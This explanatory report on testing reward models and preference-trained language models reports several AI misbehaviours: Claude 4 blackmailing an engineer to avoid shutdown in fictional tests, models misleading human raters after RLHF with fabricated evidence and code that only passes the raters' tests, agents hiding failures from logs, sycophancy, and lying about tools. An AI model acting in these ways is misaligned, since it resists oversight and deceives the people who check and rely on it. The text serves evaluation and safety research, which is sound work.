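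A harder test pairs a better response with a worse one written in a more attractive style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best at the time struggled to beat random guessing on such pairs. One DPO-trained Llama model ranked only 15% of them correctly. DPO models did better than ordinary reward models on this benchmark, but Lin and colleagues found the opposite on new datasets. Which kind of model transfers better may therefore depend on how the test data differ from the training data.

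### Reward models on agent tasks

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or an email account. Its trajectory on a task is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results. A reward model for agents has to score whole trajectories, which look quite different from the chat responses in most preference datasets.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories in seven groups. Its average weights the groups equally. Language models chose the preferred trajectories, and human annotators checked a sample. The table shows four of the scorers and two of the groups.

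| Scorer | Average | Refusing unsafe requests (51 pairs) | Hard planning over several turns (73 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.2% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 84.8% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 65.9% | 53.9% | 61.4% |

A scorer's average does not show which tasks it does poorly on. Qwen-Plus has the highest average of any scorer in the study but is near chance on unsafe requests. GPT-5 is much better on unsafe requests but near chance on hard planning.

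The conventional reward models, which score each trajectory, all got between 49% and 59% on unsafe requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked the right response on 96.7% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, so success on chat is a poor guide to performance on agent tasks. With 51 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, too small to explain the gap.

The result could reflect a bias towards longer trajectories rather than an inability to recognise unsafe actions. In this group, the rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the preferred ones 1,219, so a reward model that favours length would often choose the rejected one. The other groups have almost no difference in average length. An evaluator would need safety pairs of matched length to separate the two explanations.

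Wang, Hu and colleagues also read some of the errors and found that judges often overlooked a harmful final step if it followed many harmless ones, and tended to favour trajectories with unnecessary tool calls. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where people labelled individual steps, language models acting as reward models were also biased towards positive labels. A larger or more capable judge helps, but *ToolPRMBench* (2026) found that size and capability were not enough without training on agent tasks.

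### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

The policy may also behave differently when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests in matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools that could, for example, make wire transfers or change a student's grade. They gave 384 of these sets to each of five open models. Fixed rules checked whether each tool call did something forbidden, such as skipping a required approval.

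They measured how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over:

unsafe tool calls on requests the model refused in chat / requests the model refused in chat

With ordinary prompts, this was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B and 10% for Command R 7B. Qwen3-14B had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, so it would have looked fairly safe in a chat test. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

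The tool versions of the prompts also name specific tools, so some of the difference may come from that wording rather than from having the tools. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt, which sets the model's role, cut Gemma 3 27B's figure from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%.

These are fairly small open models, but Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted by The Decoder, some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations appeared when the model operated a graphical interface.

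In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated how such a gap arises. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly used for chat. But in fictional tests where Claude 4 acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had encouraged the blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in what the safety training covered. Further safety training reduced the behaviour, which supports their conclusion.

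The researchers' first remedy also produced a misleading result. They generated dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

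Training on dilemmas like the test's nearly eliminated misbehaviour there, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

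Other training worked better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude, which has no tools or opportunity to misbehave, gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat training also helped a little, even though none of the tasks required the tools.

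These experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models, and even the broader audit covers a limited set of situations. Small changes to a test can also affect the results. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

### Training that carried over

Training on one kind of situation can improve behaviour in very different ones. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. They replaced 5% of its usual reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations that called for those traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

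The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. One of the improvements was on a test of deceptive tool use, although the new training didn't target behaviour with tools.

The team checked whether the model improved only because the added conversations resembled the tests. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. When the team instead left out conversations about health and science, the model improved on health tests.

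Another experiment used the same kind of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven. The improvement therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from exposure to the conversations alone.

The 53 tests overlap in what they measure, so they are not 53 independent confirmations. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so another run might give somewhat different results.

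In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to fix ten problems, including deception and flattery, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept one more hidden from them.

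For each problem, the leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose methods for a final test, in which another AI system probed the model in conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods also reduced almost all the problems in the final test. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark results, because nobody had used the final test to choose a method. But it only shows improvement over the untrained model, so the chosen methods may still leave plenty of bad behaviour.

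The scoring rule probably helped the improvements generalise. For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner calculated what fraction of the gap the method closed between the original score and a perfect one. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n figures and takes the nth root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well if it ignores one benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

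### Why some training transfers

These results seem to depend more on what the training taught than on how closely it resembled the test. Health conversations improved behaviour in coding, while dilemmas that closely resembled Anthropic's test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude improved much more from examples that explained good behaviour than from examples that only showed it, and OpenAI's conversations helped only with the right reward.

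Variety in benchmarks and training also seems to help. The Fellows' agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and Anthropic got better results when it varied the tools and instructions in chat training. A model can pass one narrow test in many ways unrelated to the quality the test is meant to measure, but fewer of those shortcuts will work on several different tests.

OpenAI and the Fellows asked whether training made a model better than a comparison model, while the Claude 4 case concerned whether a trained model still misbehaved in new situations. A model can do better than the comparison model and still misbehave. For example, a score of 40% for avoiding cheating is a large improvement on 14%, but it is still poor.

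The best-supported explanation is that training transfers when it rewards a general quality across varied situations. No study has tested this by changing one factor at a time across the same set of models. A developer therefore can't assume that training will transfer just because it was varied or included reasons, and still needs to test the policy on situations unlike those in its training data.

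### Building shifted tests

The evaluator first lists how the training data differs from the use that the claim covers. The most informative tests then change one thing at a time, so that a drop in performance has a clear cause.

| What changes | What stays the same | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | Prompts' meaning and which response is better | People check a sample |
| Subject of the prompts | Annotators and the models that write the responses | New comparisons |
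| Responses, now written by the current policy | Prompts and annotators | New comparisons |
| Users | Prompts and responses | New users compare the old pairs |
| Task, now with tools | The underlying request | Rules or people check each action |

Another test should change everything at once, because real use often does. It can use comparisons from a separate dataset. This is similar to splitting the data by date, but the shift is usually larger.

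Shifted pairs need the same checks as any others. People should confirm that a reworded response still means the same thing as the original. Preferred and rejected responses should have similar lengths, or the evaluator should report results by length, to avoid the uncertainty in Plan-RewardBench's safety group. Agent tests should look like real work, since the policy could behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

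At least one shifted test should stay out of development entirely. A good score is weaker evidence of transfer once developers have used the test to choose training data or pick between models, and it may be no evidence if they have trained on close copies of the test.

Rare groups need deliberate sampling. A random sample would have to contain 20,000 pairs to include 400 from a group that makes up 2% of use. It is far cheaper to collect 400 pairs from that group directly and then weight the results by each group's share of use. For the service with high-stakes questions, the report would look like this:

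| Group | Share of use | Test pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 98% | 1,000 | 75% | 72–78% |
| High-stakes questions | 2% | 400 | 50% | 45–55% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 1,400 | 74.5% | 72–77% |

The evaluator should report the worst group's score alongside the average. As with domains, the evaluator should choose the groups in advance and retest any surprisingly low score on fresh pairs. Reporting how often people agree within each group also helps, because an accuracy of 60% may be close to the ceiling for poems but is a serious failure on drug doses, where most questions have a right answer.

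Failures in real use should lead to new test groups. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. A developer who trains on such exercises needs a different test to check whether the behaviour has gone.

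## Checking whether preferred answers are safe answers

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly, even for new users and tasks, and still favour harmful answers. One reason is that a comparison records which of two responses is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

Suppose someone writes, "My chest has felt tight for an hour and my left arm aches. What should I do?" Response A is "Probably a pulled muscle. Rest, and see a doctor next week if it still hurts." Response B is "Probably a pulled muscle. Go for a run to loosen it." Labellers pick A, because resting is less dangerous than running. A reward model that gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1 predicts this choice with 88% confidence, so the pair counts as correct. But these can be symptoms of a heart attack, and the user could die by following either answer.

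The scores don't reveal the danger. Only the gap between them matters, so no particular score marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable.

The same problem affects a whole test set. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, both responses are safe in 600, one is safe in 250, and neither is safe in 150. Even if labellers always choose the safe response when only one is safe, a scorer that matches every label picks an unsafe response 15% of the time.

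### Labelling safety separately

The remedy is to ask separately whether each response is safe. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked every response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the chest pain question, A would probably win both rankings, but both responses would be labeled unsafe.

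These labels give the scores a meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the usual Bradley–Terry way, but its training penalty also includes this term for each response:

ln(1 + exp(−s × cost))

Here, s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. If the cost model gives response A, which is unsafe, a cost of 0.5, the term adds 0.47 to the penalty. A cost of −0.5 would add 0.97. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

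Dai and colleagues then trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its *average* cost below a limit, because guaranteeing that every response is safe is much harder. A policy can meet such a limit and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. With a limit of zero, a policy would pass if 99 answers had a cost of −1 and one had a cost of 20. Evaluators should therefore count unsafe answers instead of averaging the costs of all answers.

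*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief and people recover from it without outside help, while severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. With these labels, an evaluator can report insults separately from instructions for a serious crime.

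Separate rankings also seemed to improve training. The team's policy based on Llama 3 8B beat its starting model on harmlessness 92.5% of the time when it learned from separate rankings, and 86.8% when it learned from a single overall preference. The version trained on separate rankings also did better on helpfulness. But the two versions used different training algorithms, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. These win rates also don't measure how many unsafe answers the policy still gives.

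To find out how many of a policy's answers are unsafe, the evaluator has to label them. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their labels caught 94% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe ones. If a policy gave 100 unsafe answers in 10,000, the classifier would flag about 850 answers, only 94 of them unsafe, so people would still have to read the flagged answers. The classifier was much worse at grading severity, and labelled only 64% of severe cases as severe.

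### Answers that raters can't check

Safety labels and preferences both depend on people recognising bad answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes bad answers harder to recognise.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct decisions.

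The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests their evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
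|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

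The trained reading models fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

Evaluators didn't put in less effort after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward is the likely cause. The models are small and old, and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Still, a win-rate test with these evaluators would have shown an improvement even though the models had barely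 improved.

Reading a sample of the policy's wins wouldn't reliably catch these errors, since the reader can be fooled too. A better check is to include questions with known answers, hide those answers from the raters, and compare how often the raters approve wrong answers from the reference model and from the trained policy. If the rate is higher for the trained policy, the evaluator should not trust a higher win rate.

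### Work that raters don't see

Even careful raters can judge only what they see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when raters see only part of a policy's work. In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software, and raters judge it by reading a log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 points to the user and a hidden one −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A log with no message could also come from an agent that never attempted the installation, which is worth 0. If raters think there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure, they value it at 0.1 × −6, or −0.6. That is better than −5, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. Raters would prefer the visible failure only if they were more than 83% sure that the log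 with no message hid a failure.

A reward model could predict all these choices correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing it on held-out raters wouldn't either, if they read the same logs and were equally trusting.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy earns higher ratings than the truly best policy by making raters overestimate its work more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which a policy does worse work to avoid being underrated. If raters distrust silence, for example, an agent may produce long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best to raters but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to them, and prove that the first must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same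 to raters. It also applies to DPO.

Training can sometimes correct for what raters miss. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, a method that took the raters' beliefs into account found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also gave the method the raters' exact beliefs, which a developer wouldn't know. Evaluators can more simply check whether the software is installed. When they can't check the result, they should at least show raters the full record, including commands and error messages.

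### Answers that agree with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. From those features, the researchers correctly predicted which response the crowdworker had chosen in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability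 by more than about 6 percentage points.

The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a brief correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so they probably made mistakes more because the answers were hard to check than because they liked agreement.

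Agreeing with the user is often right, but Sharma's analysis of HH-RLHF did not separate warranted agreement from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The gap in this table is how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less.

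| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Arena's voters often rewarded responses that agreed with a user who was wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalised them, so it is too simple to say that people prefer agreement. The contrast doesn't show that Arena's voters are more easily flattered, because the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

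Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

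These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their earlier training data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not measure that indirect influence. For an evaluator, the origin of sycophancy matters less than whether the test would detect it. If raters reward misplaced agreement, it will count as an improvement on a preference test, whichever stage of training produced it.

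### AI judges and separate safety measures

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve this, because a judge can favor style over correctness and safety. *Style Outweighs Substance* asked four AI judges for an overall preference and for ratings on five criteria. On average, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. The judges gave all the ratings together, so their general impression of an answer may have influenced the separate scores.

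Changing the answers directly provides better evidence. When the researchers put one important factual error in each of a model's answers, its score fell by 13%. When they had the answers rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone, it fell by 96%. The sarcastic tone changes more of the text than one factual error does, but a user who relies on the answer will usually care more about the error.

The researchers also combined 19 existing tests with known answers into separate scores for knowledge, following instructions and safety. The table shows two Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO.

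| Model | Judge's win rate | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, before DPO | 4.3% | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 12.4% | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Magpie, before DPO | 18.0% | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie, after DPO | 40.8% | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

Tulu's win rate nearly tripled with almost no change in safety. Magpie became safer, but both models lost knowledge. The experiments used one judge-based benchmark and judges from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers. Even so, the results are a good reason to report safety as a separate number.

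### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of preference evidence is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

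Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who then tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users.

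OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' unease and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

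OpenAI had better evidence than most developers because real users had tried the policy on their own requests. This avoided the problems of old response pairs, artificial prompts and AI judges. Yet the model was sycophantic, which broke OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour. Favourable user tests therefore can't replace direct tests for behaviours that users may like, such as sycophancy.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. But OpenAI's account includes no test results or comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. It also doesn't show that the A/B testers liked the flattery itself,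 since they may have liked something else in the update.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still tend to support the user's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial view than against it, and the imbalance showed no upward trend over time.

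The severity of this problem depends on how sycophancy is measured. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral's models and 35% for Qwen's, but only 12% for GPT models and 11% for Gemini. Models with higher Arena ratings tended to be less sycophantic, so a model can win votes without being unusually sycophantic. But the comparison covers only 12 models, which differ in many other ways. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) warns that results can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often use AI judges without checking them against people's perception of sycophancy.

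Evaluators should test with personal information switched on if the product uses it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to the study's 2025 preprint. A preference test would therefore have ranked the sycophantic model higher, even though it gave participants worse help.

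### Can better feedback fix this?

One reply is that developers should collect better preferences by using expert raters, giving raters more help, writing down principles, or asking for feedback later.

Expertise helps, but not reliably under time pressure. The experienced programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues approved more wrong programs from the model after RLHF. For the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers. In the GPT-4o case, the experts noticed something that the user tests missed but didn't identify it as sycophancy. Experts are therefore most useful when they have enough time, know which failure to look for, and can stop a launch.

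Raters could also get help from AI systems that criticise answers, generate tests for programs, break tasks into smaller steps or debate each other. There is little evidence that this works against misleading answers. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and found that most studies had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The raters in their own study could run programs, but they still approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained. An evaluator who relies on such help should measure whether it reduces the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

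Written principles can help if they name the right quality. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Best-of-n selection then produced less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. But principles can also make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points relative to suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the risk depends on which principles are used.

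Later feedback is attractive because a user may discover that a flattering answer was bad advice. The evidence for it is indirect, since none of these experiments trained a model on how its advice turned out. Asking only whether users come back could still reward flattery. Fortune (2026) reported that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 13% more participants said they would return to the sycophantic model than to the other one. More useful feedback would record whether the program worked, whether the user saw a doctor in time or whether the quarrel ended. Developers can collect most of this only after people have acted on the answers.

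## Comparing test results with deployment and reporting the claim

Before release, evaluators have only test results, so they need to know what failure rates a test with no failures rules out. Suppose a policy answers 3,000 test prompts and none of its answers is dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A service that answers a million questions a day could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

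As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The calculation assumes independent tests and a grader that catches every failure. If the evaluator sampled 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, and failures depend mostly on the prompt, the sample is equivalent to closer to 100 independent tests and the limit is closer to 3%. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers, the limit doubles.

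The limit also holds only if the test prompts resemble those in deployment. Suppose every dangerous answer comes from questions about drug doses, which make up 2% of deployment prompts. A random sample of 3,000 prompts contains about 60 of these questions, and if none of the 60 fail, the failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 5%. If staff wrote the test prompts and left out drug doses, a clean result provides no evidence about those questions.

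### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble deployment is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, cuts each off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with it and compares the results with the forecasts.

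OpenAI reports that the forecasts were right 92% of the time about whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. That figure represents 12 of the 13 cases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The cases come from three releases in the GPT-5 series, and in each case some type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a fixed set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

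With 13 cases, the 95% interval around 92% runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 (74%) and the fixed prompts in 16 (59%). A developer can't know before release which behaviours will change a lot, so 74% is a better guide to how much to trust a new forecast. However, getting the direction of a tiny change wrong does little harm.

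Three of the six large changes that the fixed prompts failed to predict correctly were in the rate of extremist content. None of the four models produced any extremist content in response to these prompts, so the predicted change was zero each time. In real use, the rate per 100,000 replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Here are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all figures per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

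| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been closer on both of the last two rows. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate on average than that assumption, though it was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

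OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain in more detail that they registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baseline figures. The first set didn't beat the assumption of no change either.

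Most of the largest errors occurred because the simulation did not reproduce the software and tools the model uses in deployment. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may help a lot. Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because the unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code, and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is almost exactly chance.

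Other limits are harder to fix. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations don't contain the requests people will make once a more capable model exists. The ChatGPT results also leave out business customers and conversations with attached files. And because the same grader checks the forecast and the outcome, any misbehaviour it can't recognise will be missing from both, so comparing them won't reveal it.

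Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

To check a preference claim, an evaluator can have the new and current policies answer a sample of past conversations, ask people to compare the answers, and record the win rate before release. A blind trial with live users then shows whether that win rate holds. The evaluator should also forecast specific failures, because users can like a flawed policy, as they did the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

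### Fixed tests, deployment evidence and audits

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which people or AI systems actively try to make a model misbehave. Deployment Simulation belongs to the second group. The three kinds of evidence answer different questions:

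| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known failure became more or less common on the same prompts | How common it is in use, or whether there are failures nobody wrote a test for |
| Deployment evidence | How often recognisable failures occur in ordinary use | Very rare failures, or ones the monitor misses |
| Adversarial audits | That a failure is possible, and what triggers it | How often it happens, or that the policy is safe if the auditors find nothing |

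When auditors choose prompts likely to cause trouble and get 5 dangerous answers in 200 attempts, that 2.5% is not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment. But a single reproducible way to get instructions for a serious crime may be reason enough to delay a release, even if few users would find it.

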